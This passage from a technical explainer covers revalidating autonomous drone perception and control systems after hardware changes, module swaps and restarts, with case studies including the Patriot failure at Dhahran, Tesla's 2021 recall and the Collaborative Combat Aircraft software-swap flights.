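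Rotating lidars add a complication because they measure different directions at different moments. On a drone flying at 20 metres per second, a lidar that takes a tenth of a second per turn moves two metres during each scan. *CATS-V2V* (2025) points out that pairing a whole scan with the image nearest in time therefore leaves parts of it misaligned. It instead chooses an image for each camera according to when the lidar swept that camera's view, then shifts the points to where they would have been when the image was taken.

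A new sensor may also produce new images less often than the frame rate of its video. Some thermal cameras produce fewer than nine new images per second because of export restrictions, and recorders repeat frames to fill a standard 25-frame-per-second video. A tracker could then register a moving truck as repeatedly stopping and jumping forward.

A system that passes a test with a small delay may still be unsafe with a slightly longer delay. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar. Their performance held steady at the two lower levels of timing error and dropped sharply at the third. The detector with the best scores on clean data was not the most robust.

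### New computers and converted models

A detector with identical weights can give slightly different answers on a different computer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI chips use, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Chips that split up the work differently add numbers in different orders. The effect is usually tiny, but if a truck's score changed from 0.601 to 0.599, it would fall below the tracker's threshold of 0.6.

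Builders often compress a model to make it run faster on a small computer, typically by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Each number can then take only 256 values, so the conversion software has to set the range they cover, often by running the model on sample images. Suppose the sample images all show farmland, and a value inside the detector stays between 0 and 6 on them, so the software sets the range to 0 to 6. If bright snow later produces a 9, the compressed model records it as 6. The compressed detector might match the original on farmland but do much worse on snow, even though the builder trained the original on both. Conversion can also replace an operation that the new chip doesn't support with an approximate equivalent.

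The Department of Defense's testing manual requires evaluators to consider these effects but sets no limit on how much the output may change. A builder can run the original and converted detectors on stored frames, including some taken in snow and at dusk, and compare their outputs, as it would after retraining a detector.

A faster computer can cause problems too. If the tracker's programmers assumed one frame per second and the new computer processes two, a truck moves half as far between frames, so the tracker calculates half its true speed. A computer may also slow down when it gets hot, so one that needs 0.7 seconds per frame in an air-conditioned office could need 1.2 seconds after two hours in the sun. The average processing speed doesn't show this slowdown, so engineers need to measure the slowest frames at the highest temperature the drone will encounter.

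### Weight, power and vibration

New equipment can also affect existing sensors. Extra weight affects how quickly a drone can stop and turn, and it can change what the camera covers. A heavier multirotor drone may have to tilt further forward to keep its speed. Suppose its camera is fixed to the body and the top edge of the image points 10 degrees below the horizon. At an altitude of 60 metres, the view reaches 340 metres ahead, but with three more degrees of tilt it reaches only 260 metres.

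A lighter camera can also shake more and blur the image. Drones often carry cameras on rubber mounts, which reduce vibration only above about 1.4 times the mount's natural frequency. Suppose that frequency is 20 hertz with the old camera and the propellers shake the drone at 35 hertz. The mount then cuts the shaking by about half. If the new camera weighs half as much, the natural frequency rises to 28 hertz and the same mount nearly doubles the shaking. If this makes the 60-degree camera rotate at 20 degrees per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, the image smears by about 6 pixels, a third of the length of the distant truck.

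A more powerful computer draws more current and gives off more heat. The current can disturb a nearby compass, and a sudden load can lower the supply voltage enough to restart a sensor. Heat can make a thermal camera drift or bend a bracket slightly. *MambaFusion* lists thermal expansion, vibration and mounting stress as causes of calibration drift in vehicles, so a drone aligned correctly in the workshop may not stay aligned.

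### A revalidation sequence for new hardware

After choosing a replacement camera and a new computer for the patrol drones, the builder can start with a bench check, which is cheap and finds major faults. Engineers measure the camera's noise, resolution and frame rate, and film a running clock to measure the delay between an event and the arrival of its image. They also run the detector on the new computer in a heated chamber for as long as a full flight. Bench tests don't reproduce flight vibration or low sun, and testing one camera doesn't show how much cameras of the same model vary.

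Engineers then check the calibration, often with a checkerboard a few metres away, but at 3 metres a 0.5-degree error shifts a point by only 2.6 centimetres. They should also use a surveyed marker about 100 metres away, because Lee and colleagues' results show that agreement between the drone's own sensors isn't enough. They can test how consistently the mount positions the camera by removing the camera, refitting it and measuring again. This check can still miss movement that begins only when the drone heats up or vibrates in flight.

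The builder then mounts the old and new cameras on one drone and records the same scenes with both. This separates the effect of the camera from that of the weather and traffic, and engineers can transfer many labels from one recording to the other. The agency should keep a few working old cameras for this purpose. However, the two cameras can't occupy the same spot, and Embacher and colleagues' results suggest that a change of position alone can matter. The drone also carries extra weight, so it vibrates differently from the finished version.

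Replaying both recordings through the detector shows which objects it finds with one camera but not the other, and the builder can apply the same paired statistics as for a retrained model. The replay should run on the new computer at the original speed, because feeding in frames one at a time would hide any backlog. Engineers can also add artificial delays and rotations until the detector fails, to measure how much of each it can tolerate. But the recordings contain only the conditions the drone flew in and, as with a retrained model, can't show where the drone would have flown with the new hardware.

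A limited field test covers that last point. A few drones in their final configuration fly complete missions over a restricted area containing vehicles and volunteers whose positions the testers record independently. Fifty hours of flying would expose most everyday problems with focus, glare and tracking, but would probably miss a fault that appears once every 100 hours on average. A test in June can't show how the camera performs in snow. Engineers should repeat the calibration check after the test, because a camera that has moved half a degree in 50 hours is unlikely to stay aligned for a year.

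## Swapping autonomy modules

The border agency may also want to replace part of the drone's software, for example by buying a better tracker from another company. Engineers call a part a module if it has a defined interface and they can replace it without replacing the rest. If the tracker is a module, the agency doesn't have to wait for the original builder or pay whatever the builder asks.

The Pentagon calls designing weapons with replaceable modules a modular open systems approach. Designers put each function in its own module and connect the modules through interfaces that other companies can build to, much as appliance makers design for a standard wall socket. A weapon can have thousands of interfaces, so designers open only the important ones, such as those around parts likely to change or fail. The Pentagon mainly hopes this will make upgrades faster and cheaper. *Weapon Systems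 Acquisition* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts operation and upkeep at about 70 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost.

The Department of Defense has encouraged open systems for about 30 years, and US law now requires weapon programmes to use the modular approach "to the maximum extent practicable". Of the 20 programmes GAO examined, 14 reported using it to at least some extent. Some had designed the whole system so that rivals could compete for upgrades, while others mainly wanted theirs to work with other systems. None of the 20 had formally compared the costs and benefits, so the expected savings are still mostly unproven.

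Modularity is hard to add later. The B-52 bomber's new radar was going to be modular, but the Air Force told the programme to save money by using an existing radar, and officials then judged it too expensive to make that radar modular. The Navy and Air Force each have a missile derived from the same older one. The Navy decided against a modular design because of cost and schedule, while Air Force leaders insisted on one and expect later upgrades to be quicker and cheaper. Comparing the two missiles may eventually show whether the early expense of modularity pays off.

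Interface standards cover things like plugs, power and data. A learned module can meet such a standard and still make errors that the next module can't handle.

### An interface contract for the detector and tracker

An interface contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Two modules fit together if the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the other. A new module can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

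Suppose the drone's detector assumes one image per second from an approved, calibrated camera, in daylight, over dry or snowy ground. Its contract with the tracker might then be:

| Subject | What the detector guarantees | Why the tracker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A list of boxes, each with a class and a score from 0 to 1 | To read the message |
| Timing | One message per image within 0.7 seconds, even if the list is empty | It counts lists without a vehicle to decide that the vehicle has gone |
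| Scores | Of the boxes with scores near 0.6, 55 to 65 percent contain a real object | It discards boxes below 0.6 |
| Misses | At most 5 percent of images of a vehicle, and at most one run of three or more misses per hour of tracking | It drops a vehicle after three misses in a row |
| False detections | At most one per 100 images, and never twice running in the same place | It starts following an object after two matching boxes |

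An ordinary data specification would include the format and perhaps the time limit. The other guarantees describe the detector's behavior, which engineers can only check by measurement. None of the contract's guarantees apply at night.

### Swaps that respect the format but break the tracker

Suppose a tracker receives one image per second and loses a truck after three missed detections in a row. If the old detector misses the truck in 5 percent of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the tracker loses the truck about once every 2.3 hours. A new detector misses the truck in only 3 percent of images, but its misses come in runs of six, for instance when the truck drives through patchy shade. One such run occurs every 200 images on average (6 ÷ 0.03), so the tracker loses the truck about every 200 seconds, or about 42 times as often as before.

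The new detector would beat the old one on a test set of separate photographs, because such a set can't contain runs. An hour of video would reveal about 18 runs. The check takes little work once somebody has written down the assumption.

Timing errors can be just as easy to miss. Suppose another new detector sends correctly formatted messages, but only when it has found something. The tracker drops a truck only after receiving three lists without it, and over an empty field the new detector sends no lists. If a truck moving at 15 metres per second parks under a bridge, the tracker keeps predicting that it is driving on, and a minute later the drone is looking for it 900 metres away.

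In both examples, the tracker's rules are in readable code. If the tracker is also a learned model, its assumptions are implicit in its weights. Engineers can discover some of them by corrupting the detector's output, for example by deleting boxes from more and more consecutive frames until the tracker fails, but they will find only the weaknesses they think to test for.

### When a better part makes the whole worse

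An obvious remedy for a mismatch is to retrain the tracker on the new detector's output. That is not always enough, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed in an early study of the problem. They defined a self-defeating improvement as one where

error(v′) ≤ error(v), but error(w′) > error(w)

Here v is a model whose output feeds another model, w. The improved version of v is v′, and w′ is w retrained on the output of v′.

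They split the second model's avoidable error into three parts, any of which can grow when v improves:

- The first model may discard information. Suppose the old detector sloppily included a truck's shadow in its box, and another model used the shadow to estimate the truck's height. A detector that draws tighter boxes scores better, but no amount of retraining can recover the height from them.
- The second model may be too simple to use the better input. It might only be able to draw a straight line between two classes when the improved input needs a curve.
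- The second model may have too few training examples to learn the new pattern, even if it could represent it.

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind a driverless car might use. One model compares the images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how many pixels each point shifts between them. The system converts the shift to a distance:

distance = constant ÷ shift

Other models then use these distances to find cars and pedestrians. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels, and an estimate that is one pixel too low puts it 0.26 metres too far away. At 50 metres the shift is 8 pixels, and the same error puts it 7 metres too far away.

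The researchers trained the old model to minimise errors in metres, so it concentrated on distant points. They trained the new one to minimise errors in pixels. Its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21 pixels, which made it the better model by the chosen measure. Within 20 metres the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but further away it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. They then retrained two designs of detector on each model's output. The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect:

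| Detector | With the old distance model | With the new distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 |

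Car detection probably got worse because most of the cars were far away. The drop for pedestrians is more surprising, since the test included only people within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. But the training data also contained distant people, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When the researchers removed the distant people from the training data, the new distance model gave better results with both designs. For Point-RCNN, though, this only returned the score to about where it had been before the distance model was upgraded.

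The losses for cars are only about a point, on one dataset, and could partly be chance. The new model may count as "better" only because the researchers measured errors in pixels, but this is realistic, since the team that builds a module usually picks the measure for it. Wu and colleagues suggest tightening what a model may output, for example by calibrating its confidence scores, as the contract's guarantee about scores does.

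### Choosing tests for an updated module

If improving one module can harm the whole system, the safe response is to test the whole system after every swap. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, asked how much of that testing a less demanding check could replace. They used a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. The task has four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own learned controller. The researchers trained four versions of each controller that differed only in their random starting values. Replacing one version with another in one phase gives 48 possible updates (4 phases × 12 ordered pairs). They ran the robot from the same 100 starting positions before and after each update.

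The low-effort check was to have a single controller run the whole task and record how often it succeeded. One reach controller succeeded 88 percent of the time, and none of the other 15 controllers got above 32 percent. Putting that reach controller into a robot that lacked it raised the robot's success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and taking it out lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. These gains and losses cancelled out when averaged over all the reach swaps, so the average effect would have made swapping reach controllers seem unimportant.

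The researchers then compared rules for accepting or rejecting an update. They counted an update as a regression unless the whole robot succeeded more often than before, so 24 of the 48 updates were regressions.

| Rule | Correct decisions (of 48) | Regressions caught (of 24) | Updates that needed a whole-robot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo check only | 36 | 13 | 0 |
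| Whole-robot test every time | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Solo check, then whole-robot test if the two versions score within 10 points | 39 | 15 | 24 |

Testing the whole robot every time did no better than the solo check because the whole-robot rule allowed drops of up to five points, while the researchers' standard allowed none. Twelve updates fell between these two limits. When the researchers used half of the runs to make the decisions and the other half to judge them, no rule was clearly best. The combined rule did better than running the same number of whole-robot tests on randomly chosen updates, but it still missed nine regressions.

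The saving is also smaller once the solo checks are counted. They took 1,600 runs (16 controllers × 100), so the combined rule needed 4,000 runs in total, compared with 4,800 for testing everything. The saving would grow with more versions, because each controller needs only one solo check however many combinations it appears in.

A drone's detector can't fly a mission by itself, so the builder would need a different way to test it alone. The effect of a swap also depends on the module's position in the chain. In a second task, opening a door, a good grasp controller raised one robot's success rate from 0 to 83 percent. A good place controller didn't help the same robot because it had always failed before reaching that phase.

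Two shortcuts failed. Measuring how differently a controller moved from its rivals did not identify the best one. Comparing files did not help select tests, because the training code was identical for every version, so comparing it selected none, and the weights always differed, so comparing them selected every test. With change impact analysis, the builder can identify which claims a new detector might affect but can't estimate how likely the damage is.

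### From 243 configurations to 11

Each of those 48 updates replaced a single module. In a fleet, several modules may change in the same year, and each may exist in several versions. If the patrol drone's camera, detector, tracker, planner and autopilot each come in three versions, there are 3^5, or 243, possible configurations. Testing each configuration for 50 flight hours would take five drones 486 days.

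Checking each new module only against the current configuration takes much less work, but it can miss faults caused by combining changes. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that improved itself in rounds. In one round it accepted seven individually safe changes. Afterwards it recognised 94 percent of real images but only 72 percent of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not correct the problem.

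Pairwise testing is a compromise. Engineers choose a small set of configurations in which every version of every module appears at least once with every version of every other module. There are 90 such pairs here (10 pairs of modules × 9 pairs of versions), and each configuration covers ten of them. Since some overlap is unavoidable, the following 11 configurations are needed to cover all 90:

| Test | Camera | Detector | Tracker | Planner | Autopilot |
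|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For example, detector 3 runs with tracker 1 in test 4, with tracker 3 in tests 7 and 11, and with tracker 2 in test 10. The whole set of tests takes 22 days.

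This works well for faults caused by a combination of two particular versions. It will probably miss a fault that requires three, because the 11 tests cover only 110 of the 270 possible triples, or 41 percent. Suppose camera 1 delivers images slightly late, detector 1 is slow and planner 2 ignores old data. Any two of these may be harmless together while all three cause a fault, and no test in the table includes that combination.

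Even a bad pair that is in the set can go undetected. Learned parts rarely fail every time, so a bad pair may only lower the share of successful missions from 90 to 80 percent. A drone with that pair would have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding in at least 18 of 20 missions, each lasting two and a half hours.

The agency can avoid much of this by allowing fewer combinations. For example, it could approve three complete configurations and program each drone not to take off in any other. This gives up some of the freedom modularity was supposed to bring, but every drone in the air then has a tested configuration.

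### Two companies' software in one flight

The US Air Force has built its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme around swappable autonomy. The aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, divides the software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which decides how to carry out the pilot's orders. According to the US Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026), this separates mission software from particular aircraft and keeps the service from depending on one supplier.

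On 24 February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype switched mission software in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed.

The flight showed that two companies' packages could work through the same interface on one aircraft, and that one package could replace the other in flight. Repeating the tasks was sensible because the aircraft and weather stayed much the same.

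It was still a planned switch between two sets of tasks. It did not show that Lattice could take over halfway through a manoeuvre or continue a mission that Hivemind had begun, and a single flight provides little evidence about rare faults. The early flights were also simple. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, the commander of the unit that experiments with the aircraft compared the software to a student pilot, saying it must first show that it can stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. He added that packages built to the standard vary in quality.

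The number of combinations to test also multiplies when autonomy modules can be swapped. Two aircraft and the two software packages then officially competing made four pairings. The Air Force matched each package with one aircraft for flight tests, and Shield AI said it had to be able to fly both aircraft in simulation because there wasn't time to flight-test everything. By June, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reported that both aircraft would go into production and that three companies were still competing to supply the software, which makes six pairings. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of the aircraft in formation and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range. These flights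 were a much harder test of Hivemind, but they weren't a harder test of swapping modules.

The Air Force also hopes that suppliers can update mission software often without risking basic flight safety. This is possible only if the flight software is sound and rejects any dangerous command, whichever package sends it.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a prototype of the other aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

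Neither the company nor the Air Force attributed the crash to a module swap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the autopilot is part of the flight software, which is separate from the interchangeable mission packages. The fault was therefore in the layer meant to keep the aircraft safe while other software changes.

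General Atomics' standard autopilot had 9.3 million flight hours behind it, on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard, the company's president said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could handle a fighter's sharp turns. The earlier hours were evidence about a different module in a different kind of aircraft, and the new design had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without a failure would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a fault that shows up in one flight in 15.

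An Air Force official told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the programme's policy of taking risks in testing instead of in operations (*General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). Losing a prototype over a desert is better than losing a fielded aircraft, provided testing continues long enough to find the remaining faults.

The interface contract for the patrol drone's autopilot should state the range of weights and balance points the autopilot assumes. A new camera or battery can change the drone's weight and balance, even if the part's supplier never touches the autopilot.

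## Restarts and loss of state

A system's state is all the information it holds while it runs, including its operating mode, the time, its settings and the objects it is tracking. A restart erases some of this information and may replace the rest with old values.

### What a restart changes

| Information | What a restart can do | Possible effect on the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Set it to zero or a default date | New images carry times that don't match the other sensors |
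| Calibration values | Reload a file from before the last repair | Detections appear in the wrong place |
| Tracked objects | Erase them | The planner briefly has no people to keep away from |
| Maps | Erase changes since the last save | The drone enters an area that the agency closed that morning |
| Learned adaptations | Reset an estimate of wind or battery wear | The drone overestimates how far it can fly |
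| Operator settings | Restore the defaults | A minimum altitude of 80 metres goes back to 60 |
| Network links | Break them until the drone logs in again | The operator can't call off a task |

Startup order matters too. If the planner is ready five seconds before the detector, it has no detections during that time and could treat the ground below as empty.

A restart can also disable a monitor. The patrol drone must start returning within 30 seconds of losing its radio link. Suppose its computer restarts 25 seconds after the link fails. If the monitor counts again from zero, the drone starts returning at least 25 seconds late. If the monitor starts counting only when a working link fails, the drone may never return, because the link was already down when the computer restarted.

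### Kinds of restart

After a cold start, a system has only what was in permanent storage. In a warm start, it also recovers some of its working memory, for example from a copy it saved a few seconds earlier. Some of this recovered information may no longer be true.

On 6 April 2022, a self-driving TuSimple test truck veered left on an Arizona highway and scraped a concrete barrier before the safety driver regained control. According to an internal company report, described by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it. The system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, long enough for a truck at 65 miles per hour to travel 4.4 kilometres.

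TuSimple blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University replied that nobody should be able to engage a system that isn't working, and that a truck should ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. Their argument is stronger, because TuSimple's own fix was to add automatic checks.

Saved information needs a time stamp and an expiry limit. *Daedalus 2* (2024) describes an experiment for a research rocket whose computer regularly saves its operating state, the time and the last page of memory it wrote. After an unexpected reboot, the computer resumes from that record, leaving a safety margin because it may have written more pages since the last save.

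Restarting a single part is often quicker, but the other parts keep running on old assumptions. If only the detector restarts, the tracker may spend ten seconds predicting where a truck is without new detections. *Initialization & Resets*, from the drone maker ModalAI, describes a position estimator with two levels of reset, so that a brief disturbance doesn't wipe out a healthy estimate. A partial restart can also leave shared hardware stuck. *STM32H7 ES0445 2.3.1 watchdog reset scope on CubeOrangePlus / H7 targets*, a forum post for users of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, warns of a chip on which restarting one processor core can lock hardware that the whole chip needs.

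During a mission, the vehicle keeps moving while its computer is down. ArduPilot uses a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the software hangs. *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* warns that a restart in flight "may or may not save the vehicle". In the meeting notes *Dev Call Apr 15 2019 2300 UTC* (2019), ArduPilot's developers expected a copter to "simply plummet on reboot".

NASA requires safety-critical software to start and restart in a known safe state. The safe state depends on the phase of the mission, so switching the motors off is safe on the ground but not at a height of 60 metres. NASA also describes software that records failed starts so that it can switch to a simpler mode instead of repeating the same failure.

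### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Running for too long without a restart can also be dangerous. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery at the nearby air base did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. At the time of the attack, the computer had been running for more than 100 hours.

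After the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and processes signals only from that region, called the range gate. It needs the missile's speed and the time since the last detection to make this prediction. The clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

However, 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 article, explains that the computer kept only the first 23 binary digits after the point:

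exact: 0.0001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001…

stored: 0.0001 1001 1001 1001 1001 100

The missing digits are worth 0.1 × 2^−20, so each count came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. After 100 hours:

counts = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 = 0.3433 seconds

range gate shift = 0.3433 × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Range gate shift (metres) |
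|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are GAO's and imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives the speed as about 3,750 miles per hour (1,680 metres per second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. Either figure for the final shift is several times what the range gate could tolerate.

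A slow clock doesn't fully explain the failure, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times come from the same slow clock, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

According to Skeel, an earlier software change stopped the errors from cancelling. The Army had modified the Patriot several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one modification added a more accurate way to convert the clock's count. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. If the pulses were one second apart, the program could therefore calculate:

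360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

Skeel's only source for this is "further inquiries", but it explains an error that the slow clock alone does not. Change impact analysis is meant to catch this kind of mistake. Tracing every use of the clock would have revealed the places that still had the old conversion.

On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach that limit after about 20 hours, but the officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. American commanders had decided against using data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, so they could not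 easily check.

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have interrupted protection for at most four and a half minutes a day. But on 21 February the Army warned Patriot users only of "very long run times", without saying how long that was.

The Army had released corrected software on 16 February. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, reports that the cassettes carrying it left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by running for long periods. Restarting the battery would have given it a chance to engage, but might not have saved the soldiers, since there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

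### Tesla's October 2021 recall

A fault can also appear when only part of a computer has been asleep. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent software version 2021.36.5.2 to drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance before general release. The next morning, some reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA as recall 21V-846, attributes the problem to a communication fault that the update introduced between two on-board chips. The fault occurred when a car woke from Sentry Mode, which watches the surroundings of a parked car, or from Summon Standby Mode, because one of the chips had been in a low-power sleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than expected. This could produce negative velocities for other vehicles, which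 could trigger a warning or emergency braking.

The update introduced a fault that was triggered when a car woke up. If engineers had tested the new version only in cars that were fully awake, they would probably have missed it. Tesla doesn't explain how inconsistent running led to negative velocities. The software may have used video frames late or in the wrong order, so that a car pulling away seemed to be coming closer.

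| Date in 2021 | What Tesla did |
|---|---|
| 23 October, late | Released the update |
| 24 October, from morning | Received the first reports; within hours, cancelled pending installations and disabled warnings and emergency braking on affected cars, returned cars to an earlier version, or both |
| 24 October, by evening | Reproduced the fault reliably, found the cause and wrote a corrected version |
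| 25 October, morning | Finished overnight tests, began sending out the correction and switched the functions back on |
| 26 October | Decided to carry out a recall |
| 29 October | Filed the recall report, with the correction on all but 17 of 11,704 cars |

In an amended filing in December, Tesla raised the number of cars to 11,728 and confirmed that all had the correction by 12 November. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla responded quickly, but switching off emergency braking to stop false alarms also left drivers without its protection in real emergencies.

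Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, 100 test cars in ordinary use for the same time would have had a 28 percent chance of producing at least one report. Deliberately putting cars to sleep and waking them would have been a much more efficient test, because Tesla could reproduce the fault reliably within a day.

### Planned restarts

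Software rejuvenation means restarting a system before it fails. The usual reason is software aging, which *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) defines as a decline in performance, or the appearance of failures, after a system has run continuously for a long time. A common cause is a program that doesn't release memory it has finished with. If the patrol drone has 1,200 megabytes free and loses 40 an hour, it runs out after 30 hours. Signs of aging include shrinking free memory and slower responses.

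Rejuvenation can prevent such failures if the restart comes early enough. For the Patriot, Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning to operators two hours before so that they could restart at a better time.

Regular restarts can also remove an intruder's software. In the method that *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023) describes for drones, the drone saves a clean copy of its software before it connects to a network. A protected timer later restores that copy. The longest time an attacker could have control is:

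T_UC = T_MC + T_RB

where T_MC is the time the drone flies while connected and T_RB is the time it takes to restore the copy. If these are 10 seconds and half a second, the drone must be able to survive 10.5 seconds of the worst commands an attacker could send.

*FIRED* (2017) tested frequent restarts on a real quadcopter. An ordinary reboot took about 1.5 seconds, long enough for a drone without thrust to fall 11 metres, and the quadcopter crashed very often. The researchers then saved a copy of the memory just after start-up and restored it at each reset, which took about 3 milliseconds. With this method, the quadcopter hovered steadily when reset every second, but it began to oscillate at intervals between half a second and one second. In wind from several fans, it was steadier with resets every eight seconds than every second.

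The saved copy had to include the sensor calibration, because the quadcopter could not repeat it in flight. For autonomous flight, the copy also had to include the route, so operators could not change the route mid-flight unless the new one was stored separately.

### Restarting into a trusted controller

A quick restart does little good if the same fault immediately returns. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) comb ​ines restarts with a simple, formally verified controller. A more capable but unverified controller normally carries out the mission, and a checking program lets each of its commands through only if the vehicle would stay safe. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the trusted programs miss a deadline, a watchdog restarts the whole computer, and the simple controller always takes control first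 after the restart.

The design works only if the vehicle stays safe while the computer is down. Let S be the set of safe conditions, such as altitudes above the minimum, and let I be a smaller set from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. If c is the length of one control cycle and r is the restart time, every command sent at time t must satisfy:

x(t + c) ∈ I

x(t + c + r) ∈ I

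x(s) ∈ S for every moment s from t to t + c + r

Here x is the vehicle's condition, including its position and speed. The first line covers the case where nothing fails. The other two cover a fault just after the computer sends a command, in which case the motors keep following that command for the rest of the cycle and the whole restart.

The researchers tested this on a bench-mounted model helicopter with two motors. They shortened the computer's restart from seconds to at most 250 milliseconds. The control cycle was 50 milliseconds. They then introduced seven kinds of fault, and the helicopter stayed safe in every case. The simple controller handled three without a restart, including commands for maximum voltage in the wrong direction. The other four, including a frozen operating system, caused a restart.

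These results assume that the hardware works, that no fault changes what the trusted programs do, and that the system runs long enough after each restart to send at least one good command. A longer restart shrinks the set I, sometimes until it is empty.

Suppose the computer that runs the patrol drone's planner restarts while the separate autopilot keeps following the last speed command. The drone is descending at 4 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and must stay above 60 metres. The planner sends one command a second. The lowest altitude at which the planner may order this descent is:

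60 + 4 × (1 + r) + 4² ÷ (2 × 2)

A nine-second restart requires 104 metres, and a 19-second restart requires 144 metres. If the builder programs the autopilot to level off after two seconds without a command, 72 metres is enough however long the restart takes.

### A restart test plan for the patrol drone

Most restart tests can take place on a bench, with a simulator supplying the sensor data.

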